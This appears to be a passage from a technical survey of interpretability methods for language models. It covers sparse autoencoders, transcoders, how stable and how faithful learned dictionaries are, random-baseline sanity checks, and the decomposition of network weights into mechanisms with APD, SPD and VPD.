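The residual stream has no neurons, so it needs a different treatment even if most neurons have clear meanings. The usual way to separate its features is with a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions in which each activation is the sum of a few. The idea comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements. This is possible if most of the numbers are zero, and the superposition hypothesis makes the same assumption about features.

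### Reading features whose directions are known

Suppose we know the directions w₁ to w_d, and at most k of the d features are active on any one input. The number of dimensions m that the layer needs then depends on how we read the features.

A linear reader has one fixed vector vᵢ for each feature and estimates the feature's strength as vᵢ·h. If the directions are more or less random, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√m, so each active feature adds an error of about that size to every other reading. In the worst case the k errors all have the same sign and add up to k/√m. Keeping the total below a tolerance ε requires

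k/√m ≤ ε, that is, m ≥ k²/ε²

The full result has an extra factor of log d, because the reader must succeed for all d features and some pairs overlap more than usual.

Choosing the directions more cleverly hardly helps. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that, when k is small compared with d, any linear reader needs a width m of at least the order of (k²/log k) × log(d/k). The proof uses the d-by-d table of products vᵢ·wⱼ. Accurate readings require entries near 1 on the table's diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. But the vectors have only m entries each, so the table's rank is at most m, and a table of low rank cannot be that close to the identity matrix. Some entries off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k in size. The same argument applies to every large subset of the features, so many entries are this large, and at least one reader must have them with 2k different features.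 At least k of those entries share a sign, so an input that activates k of the corresponding features pushes the reading's error past the tolerance ε.

Sparse optimization escapes this limit by estimating all the strengths together. The standard version, basis pursuit, looks for the strengths that

minimize |f₁| + … + |f_d| while satisfying f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d = h

Minimizing the sum of absolute values favors solutions in which most strengths are exactly zero. A width on the order of k × log(d/k) is then enough to recover every strength exactly, provided that no small group of directions comes close to canceling out. Wide angles between directions do not ensure this. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as they can be. The three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same representation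 as an input with none active.

For a linear reader, the worst case may be too strict a standard. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random directions and a fixed set of active features. The errors then have random signs and largely cancel, adding up to about √(k/m) instead of k/√m. Interference stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

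m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

which grows only linearly with k. The table applies the different growth rates to a million features with 100 active at once. It leaves out the tolerance and all constant factors, so only the contrast between the rows means anything.

| Reader | Inputs covered | Width grows like | For d = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all | k² ln d | 138,000 |
| Linear | most | k ln d | 1,400 |
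| Sparse optimization | all | k ln(d/k) | 920 |

Most sparse dictionaries read features with a linear step and a threshold, like the ReLU reader in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear reader barely improves the worst case. The ReLU reader did well in the example only because its errors were rare. Vompa's more encouraging result depends on the features' directions being unrelated to which features occur together. When they are related, as in the small networks of Prieto and colleagues, the errors may not cancel.

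### Finding unknown directions

Researchers must work out both the directions and the strengths in a trained model using only the activations it produces on many texts. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that they have found the right directions. If "Christmas" and "December" were always active together and in the same proportion, one direction for the pair would reconstruct the activations just as well as two.

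Under some assumptions, the feature directions are unique. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most k features with non-negative strengths, and that no group of 2k directions comes close to canceling out. They also assume that every combination of k features occurs somewhere, with enough variation in the strengths. Then no dictionary of any size can describe the activations exactly with fewer than k active entries, and a dictionary smaller than the true one needs at least 2k active entries on some input. Any dictionary with the same size and sparsity as the true one must be the true one.

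They explain the result by analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". This saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better if the two sometimes appear apart.

No collection of text contains every combination of 100 concepts, so the last assumption cannot hold literally. Peng and colleagues also prove a result with weaker assumptions, which they call the recovery principle. It states that a dictionary too small for all the features will still contain close approximations of the most common ones. The proof assumes that, for any two features, each is fairly often active without the other, and that the dictionary's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. However,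 Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which even the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for every activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that instead estimates all the strengths in one quick step and learns the directions at the same time. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record its activations h at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few of its n latents, where n is usually many times the width m.

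The encoder computes the strength of each latent in the same way that a simple MLP computes a neuron:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions D₁ to D_n in proportion to these strengths:

ĥ = c + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_nD_n

Training adjusts the vectors uᵢ and Dᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which discourages using many latents at once, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖Dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

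The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature and miss weak features altogether. Suppose that only one latent is active and that its direction, of length one, matches the feature perfectly. If the feature's true strength is a and the latent's strength is z, training minimizes (a − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest strengths on each token and setting the rest to zero. However, it uses the same number of latents on every token, however simple or complicated the text. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let this number vary. BatchTopK sets only the average number over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

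Training can also leave many latents "dead", meaning that they almost never activate. In work at OpenAI that Shi and colleagues review, up to 90% of the latents in large dictionaries were dead without countermeasures. Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and training dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the other latents, reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million.

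Training does not label the latents, so researchers usually label them as they do neurons, by having one language model describe the passages that activate a latent most and another test the description. The label summarizes when the latent is active, but does not by itself show whether the language model being studied uses the latent's direction.

### Imitating a layer

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. Following a computation through an MLP is harder because its neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one latent on a later one depends on everything else in the activation. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through a few active latents.

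Replacing the MLPs with transcoders makes the connections between latents much simpler. If latent i in one layer and latent j in a later layer are both active, the direct contribution of i to j is

zᵢ × (Dᵢ·uⱼ)

where Dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and uⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The second factor is the same for every input, so a researcher can compute it once from the transcoders' weights. Attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer back through its latents, build on this property.

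The formula describes the transcoders' computation and applies to the model itself only as far as they imitate it accurately. It also takes the attention patterns as given. Shi and colleagues report that the inventors of transcoders found them as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. These results on accuracy may conflict because each team tuned its own method better.

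### Scaling Monosemanticity

The approach reached its high point in May 2024. Eight months earlier, *Towards Monosemanticity* had extracted readable latents from a one-layer model, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

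Many of the latents were abstract, responding to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. One responded to discussions of brain science, and others to sarcasm, flattery, deception and errors in code. Strengthening a latent often changed the model's output in line with the latent's label, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

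Templeton and colleagues checked the labels by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well each one fitted the text that activated its latent, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For their most detailed examples, they chose latents that were easy to interpret, so the examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, which left roughly 12 million in use. The researchers acknowledged that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether it captured the model's computations.

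A dictionary's size also doesn't measure how many features a model has, because researchers choose that size. Gemma Scope later released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, using over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3. Gemma Scope notes that many of the latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

### Whether there is one correct dictionary

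If SAEs find the model's real units, SAEs of different sizes should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests this. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit is a combination of others).

SAE stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by moving latents into it from a larger SAE trained on the same activations. Some of these latents resemble ones the smaller SAE already has, and can replace them. Others are new, and adding them improves the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the new latents reduced the mean squared error by about 10%. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, as one would expect of a smaller dictionary.

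The test of atomicity gives a more troubling result. It trains a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first. A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance of 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 dictionary, using about four latents for each direction. Many latents that looked like single units were therefore partly combinations of others. The sparsity objective favors such combinations, because a red square then activates one latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for "red" and "square". The test examines only the geometry of the directions, so it does not show whether GPT-2 itself handles the parts separately.

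Peng and colleagues dispute the general view that units are unstable. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. If the recovery principle holds, the common features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the share of principal components that matched was usually zero and never above 15%.

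Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This is far higher than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so matching latents can still differ considerably. When the researchers compared latents by when they were active instead of by direction, the share was 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

They call a direction that mixes several features a molecule, and expect molecules to separate as the SAE grows. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for these. The largest SAE's latents were only proxies for the true features, though, and an even larger SAE might split them again.

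SAEs of the same size can learn some different latents when only the random numbers that begin their training differ. In a comparison by Leask that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of the directions in one SAE with 3,072 latents had a match in another, by the same 0.7 standard. Other studies find much less agreement. Agreement also depends on the training objective. In one set of experiments, SAEs trained to reconstruct activations were stable from run to run, while those trained purely to preserve the model's output learned different features.

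Gerasimov and colleagues looked at which latents fail to reappear from one run to the next. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but they tended to fall within the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. Different sets of axes can describe the same subspace, so the subspace may be a real part of the model's representation even when the individual latents in it are arbitrary.

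### Features that are curves

Some features do not fit the format of a dictionary. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports the circles of weekdays and months mentioned earlier. A single latent cannot represent a circle, because it can only add a positive amount of one direction. An SAE can approximate the circle of weekdays by giving each day its own latent, but someone reading the labels would then see seven separate concepts and could miss that the days form a cycle.

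Intervention experiments suggest that the circles affect a model's answers. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying just the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the layer's whole activation. As Shi and colleagues point out, this shows that the circle carries enough information to determine the answer, but not that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 small has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Prieto and colleagues also produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so a circle in the activations does not necessarily mean that the underlying feature is circular.

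Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found stronger evidence in a counting task. The model represents the character count as a position on a curve and manipulates that curve to do the task, while the SAE's latents split the curve into discrete pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such effects more widely, with five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstruction of a curved feature kept improving as they allowed more latents, well past the dimension of the space that contains it, whereas an SAE that captured the feature compactly would need only a few latents to span that space. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. The researchers could group the latents for colors, days and temperatures using statistics of which latents fire together, but not by comparing the latents' directions. Reading such a feature requires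 grouping its latents, because a correct label for one latent describes only part of the curve.

### Random baselines

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how well the labels of its latents predict when those latents are active. Good scores are only evidence that the SAE found something the model learned if an SAE without access to anything learned would score badly.

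Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. To test a latent's description, they marked words in a passage and had a language model use the description to judge whether the right words were marked. The scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. A control that gave each word a fresh random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

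Text itself contains sparse, recognizable things, such as individual words, and a random network preserves much of that structure. An SAE can therefore describe a random network correctly without revealing anything that comes from training. The latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, regardless of depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores don't measure how abstract a latent is.

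Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The causal editing test swaps latents between words to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving others alone.

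| SAE | Share of variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also came close on the test of labels (0.88 against 0.90) and on detecting a named concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). But despite its name, a soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about the features, because its directions only need to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. It can turn towards that feature until their cosine similarity is 0.6 and still have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

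The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and its reconstruction and editing scores were clearly lower. But it matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts from a single latent, with both scoring 0.70 at one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this match to the number of latents, since among more than 70,000, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

Human judges can be misled in the same way. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which people looked for patterns in sets of sentences. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated one of the model's coordinates, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences.

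More demanding tests do distinguish trained models and SAEs from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues used transformers trained on chess games, where the position on the board is known at every move. They could reconstruct the board from the SAE latents alone with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs on a random transformer. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs still lost some of what the model represented. In another study, editing a few latents gave much less control over a known circuit in GPT-2 small when the SAEs had frozen random directions than when the directions were trained.

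### Testing with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, summed about 20 of them to make each activation, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200). The plain TopK design found 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

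This is a hard test. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the formula k ln(d/k) gives about 100 dimensions before any constant factor, so even sparse optimization would have few or no dimensions to spare. Vompa estimates the typical interference at √(20/100), or about 0.45, when the features have strengths near 1. Real activations may be less crowded, but they also contain correlated features, which the artificial data left out. The result still shows that an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation from directions that are almost all wrong.

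### What the dictionary leaves out

The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, h − ĥ, is the residual, which some researchers call dark matter. Larger dictionaries shrink it slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the formula

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, though that floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured.

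The residual is partly systematic, so it matters more than random noise would. Engels and colleagues could partly predict it from the activation with a linear formula, and could predict its size even better. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Shi and colleagues list several likely contributors to the residual, including rare features that the SAE never learned, the L1 penalty's tendency to shrink feature strengths, and parts of the activation that are not sparse.

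To measure what the omission costs, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the activation and let the model continue. A common score is

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" comes from replacing the whole activation with zeros. Suppose the normal loss is 2.5, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.8. The score is 7.2/7.5, or 96%, which sounds nearly perfect. Yet a rise of 0.3 in the loss means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a quarter on a typical token. The score is high because zeroing an activation does enormous damage. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead, which makes the comparison stricter and the scores incompatible with the others.

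The share of variance an SAE explains is a poor guide to how much it raises the model's loss, because a direction can vary a lot without having much effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found an SAE that used 593 latents near one such direction. Changing that direction at any token after the first barely affected the model. They then trained SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations. The new SAEs used two latents near that direction and raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents.

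A small residual can likewise have large effects. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents and kept the residuals as additional, unlabeled parts. Removing the SAE residuals at the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The readable latents in such a circuit therefore work only together with residuals that nobody has interpreted.

### Faults of one design and faults of the idea

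Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. TopK passed their test with equally common features, so that test is mainly evidence against particular designs. They suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per token leaves training less room to find an alternative solution. Splitting, in which several latents divide up a broad concept, and absorption, in which a latent fails to activate on part of one, also depend on the design, and nested dictionaries reduce absorption.

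SAEs also miss rare features outside the artificial test. A feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn it. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues also implies that SAEs learn common features first, which they take as a reason to build larger SAEs. But the SAEs in the artificial test already had enough latents to give each feature its own, so size was not what limited them. Peng and colleagues' theorem does not cover these SAEs, because it assumes a reconstruction error close to the lowest possible. They explained 71% of the variance, and a dictionary with the true directions could have explained far more.

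One possible cause is the encoder, which has to choose the active latents in a single step. Vompa proposes an SAE that refines its estimate over several steps, each time subtracting what it has already explained and encoding the remainder. On artificial data, however, SAEs with a similar step-by-step encoder reconstructed well but matched the true features poorly, because they exploited the overlaps between directions. Another reason to keep the encoder simple is that the next layer of the model reads its input through a linear step and a simple nonlinearity, so it may be unable to use a feature that takes many steps to extract. Vompa replies that transformers are capable of such step-by-step decoding, but it is not known whether trained language models do it.

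Bhalla and colleagues found curved features in every design they tried, which is a problem for the idea that each latent has one direction. Whether there is a single correct dictionary is also a question for SAEs in general. Peng and colleagues have the best evidence that many latents are stable, but they have shown this only for embedding models, not for models that generate text.

None of these failures refutes superposition. An SAE can merge or split features even when their directions are at right angles, so a bad dictionary may result more from the method than from the model. Leask suggests that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose the SAE size that suits their task.

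## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

Sparse dictionaries describe a network's activations, which depend on the text as well as the network, so a dictionary may merge separate concepts just because they occur together. The weights carry out the computation and are the same for every input, so some researchers try to split the weights into mechanisms. Each mechanism is a part that carries out one computation and that the network needs on only some inputs.

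*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder can describe this layer with more and more latents, each active on fewer inputs, even though the layer applies the same matrix to every input. Requiring the parts to add up to the layer's own weights leaves much less freedom to keep adding parts.

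### Storing features and computing with them

A layer can store many sparse features in few dimensions, but a network also has to compute new features, such as "in French and about dogs", from old ones. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features takes more room than storing them. For a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m′ features needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. The tasks include reordering the inputs and applying logical operations to pairs of them.

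Such a bound can come from counting the possible tasks. There are m′! ways to reorder m′ inputs, so a network that could learn any of them needs at least m′! different settings of its weights. Specifying one setting takes about m′ log₂ m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at the same rate. A network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer has about n² weights, so n must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log₂ m′). For a million features, this gives about 4,500 neurons, while the earlier formula for storage, k ln(d/k), gives 115 dimensions when ten features are active at once. Both figures leave out constant factors.

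Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to a network that can compute every task in a family. A particular task may need far fewer neurons, so the bound does not give the size of any trained language model. The bound also allows a network to compute many more features than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a one-layer MLP that uses superposition to compute "A and B" for every pair of its input features, with a small error. Their design does not show that training produces such networks. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the same task and found dense circuits, which spread the computation across many neurons.

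### The compressed-computation dispute

Braun and colleagues built a toy model that seemed to compute in superposition. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, few of them active at a time, and for each input xᵢ it must output

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The model has only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs. The trained model uses several neurons for each input, which gives a lower error than assigning one neuron to each of 50 inputs and leaving out the other 50. The researchers suspected that this solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" rather than superposition.

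*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found a simpler explanation for the low error. The model gives each input a fixed random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output also picks up small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons can lower the error by canceling some of this leakage, which is a separate task from computing extra ReLUs. The study separated the two tasks and found that the model's advantage grew with the amount of leakage and vanished without it. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the original paper, supervised the study.

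This is strong evidence about the toy model, but it does not rule out that other models compute in superposition. The finding matters here because the toy model became a standard test for methods that decompose weights.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The first of these methods was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues. It treats all the network's weights as one vector θ and looks for components P₁ to P_C, each a vector of the same length as θ. A component can therefore include weights from many neurons and several layers.

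Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses. The first makes them add up to the original weights:

L_faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C

Faithfulness here concerns the weights, unlike the faithfulness score for circuits, which compares outputs.

The second loss makes a few components sufficient on each input x. APD first has to choose which ones. Trying every combination would take far too many runs, so it estimates the effect of removing each component from the gradient, which gives the change in each output for a tiny change in each weight. If the network has d outputs f₁ to f_d, the attribution of component c is

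A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x)·P_c)² )

APD adds up the k components with the largest attributions to form a reduced set of weights κ(x). It runs the network again with these weights and compares the two outputs:

L_minimality = D( f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x)) )

where D measures the difference between them. In practice k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

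The third loss keeps each component simple. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction, and a matrix of higher rank combines several such operations. Rank only takes whole values, which makes it hard to train on directly, so APD penalizes a smooth substitute based on the singular values λ, the strengths of the separate operations:

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|^p, with p between 0 and 1

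The sum runs over the layers of all the active components.

The last two losses come from the idea that the best description is the shortest. Describing what the network does on one input takes roughly

Σ over active components (log₂ C + α × rank) bits

where log₂ C is the cost of naming a component and α is the cost of each unit of rank. Two rank-one parts that are almost always active together are cheaper to describe as a single component, because one name then covers both.

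### Three toy tests

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer.

The first was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, with 5 features in 2 dimensions and then 40 features in 10. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the right components are the separate columns. APD found the columns' directions almost exactly, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but its components were about 11% and 7% too short. Standard matrix factorizations could not have found the columns, because they give at most as many components as the matrix's rank, which is 2 in the smaller model.

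The second test used the compressed-computation model. APD started with 130 components, because some become inactive during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components at random raised the error only a little if the components for the active inputs were kept, but a lot if they weren't. Some components also computed part of a second function.

The third test divided the same 50 neurons between two layers. With 200 components this time, APD again found one component for each function, and these components used neurons in both layers. More of them mixed two functions than in the one-layer model.

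The second and third tests are weaker evidence than they first seemed. If the model's advantage comes from canceling leakage, 100 separate ReLU mechanisms may not fully describe what it learned. The tests still show that APD can separate the parts of a matrix that serve different inputs, even when those parts share neurons.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD needed too much computation for real models because every component was as large as the whole network. It was also too fragile for them, since it found the right answer only if the researchers chose k well. They could do this in toy models because they knew how many mechanisms should be active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems.

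Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one "subcomponents":

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. Storing these two vectors takes much less memory than storing a copy of the network. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Mechanisms that have higher rank or span several layers have to be assembled from subcomponents afterwards.

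SPD also replaces attributions with a test of what the network can do without. A small learned network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can lose any amount. The output has to stay close to the original under these random changes, while a penalty Σ g^p pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent should therefore have a high importance only if removing it does damage.

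This made the method less fragile for several reasons. Researchers no longer have to guess k. A subcomponent that SPD wrongly scores as unimportant usually stays partly switched on, so training can still correct the error, whereas APD gave no corrective signal to components outside the top k. SPD also tests the effect of actually removing subcomponents, which avoids the errors of gradient estimates. And because it penalizes importance rather than the size of the weights, it doesn't shrink the subcomponents. On the toy models of superposition, the cosine similarities rose to 1.000 and the lengths came within about 1% of the correct values.

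SPD also contradicted one of APD's results. In the compressed-computation model, APD had split the matrix that writes the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They also say they were originally unsure which answer was right, so this part of the test had no known answer to check against.

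### Decomposing a whole language model

The first applications to language models were partial. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated patterns, and found subcomponents for golf and basketball in GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete but very small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Random removals can look harmless on average even if certain combinations would ruin the output, so their version of the method, VPD, adds an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most damaging combination of unimportant subcomponents to weaken. Training makes the decomposition withstand that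 combination.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows the model's loss with different parts of the decomposition switched on. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
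|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents weakened at random, as in training | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with any importance raises the loss by 0.23, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about a fifth. The 205 subcomponents therefore account for much of what the model does, but they miss most of what it learned later in training.

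Many of the subcomponents have recognizable jobs, including in attention, where analyzing neurons doesn't help. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to draw information from by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. One subcomponent for keys responds to the word "it" and one for queries responds to forms of the verb "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair, which operates in several heads at once, makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. Removing the interaction between the two subcomponents in this pair destroyed that attention in all of those heads. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

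The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets. After "< u , v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents reduced this to 0.046, and the model favored other closing symbols.

They then changed the write direction of one of several subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They chose this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it, so other behaviors may be harder to edit.

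The decomposition also gives tentative evidence that the model does not rely heavily on computation in superposition. A model that did should have more mechanisms than neurons, but this one has fewer subcomponents in use than its 12,288 MLP neurons, even though the subcomponents also cover the attention matrices. The number of subcomponents may understate the number of mechanisms, because the decomposition could have missed rare ones, and some subcomponents seemed to combine two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs and one for negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

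### Whether the parts are the network's own

A set of components can sum to a network's weights and give a short description of it without matching its real mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example, in which each training input has its own component, built to produce the correct output on that input alone. One further component makes up the difference between their sum and the real weights. The reconstruction is perfect and only one component is active on each input, but the components form a lookup table that shows nothing about how the network works.

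SPD and VPD exclude such cases by requiring that unimportant components can be removed in any combination and by any amount. The lookup table fails because leaving some of the other components on would change the output. The same requirement makes VPD less likely to split mechanisms ever more finely. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above), whereas transcoders used nearly all their latents.

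The requirement also changes what circuits look like. In the bracket example, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">" when everything else was switched off, but the same 14 failed completely when an adversary could switch some of the others partly back on. A reader who saw only the first test could easily have mistaken the small circuit for the whole mechanism.

VPD only partly meets its own requirement. The researchers measured the damage from the adversary as the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. At 40, the altered model gives almost no probability to words that were likely under the original. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruins the model's predictions.

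Some of this failure may be unavoidable. If 10,000 inactive mechanisms each add interference of 0.001, half of them positive and half negative, the interference roughly cancels. But an adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of 5, so the decomposition fails the test even though each mechanism has little effect on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues make this cancellation harder to exploit by testing the same removals on a whole batch of texts, but they don't know how much robustness to demand.

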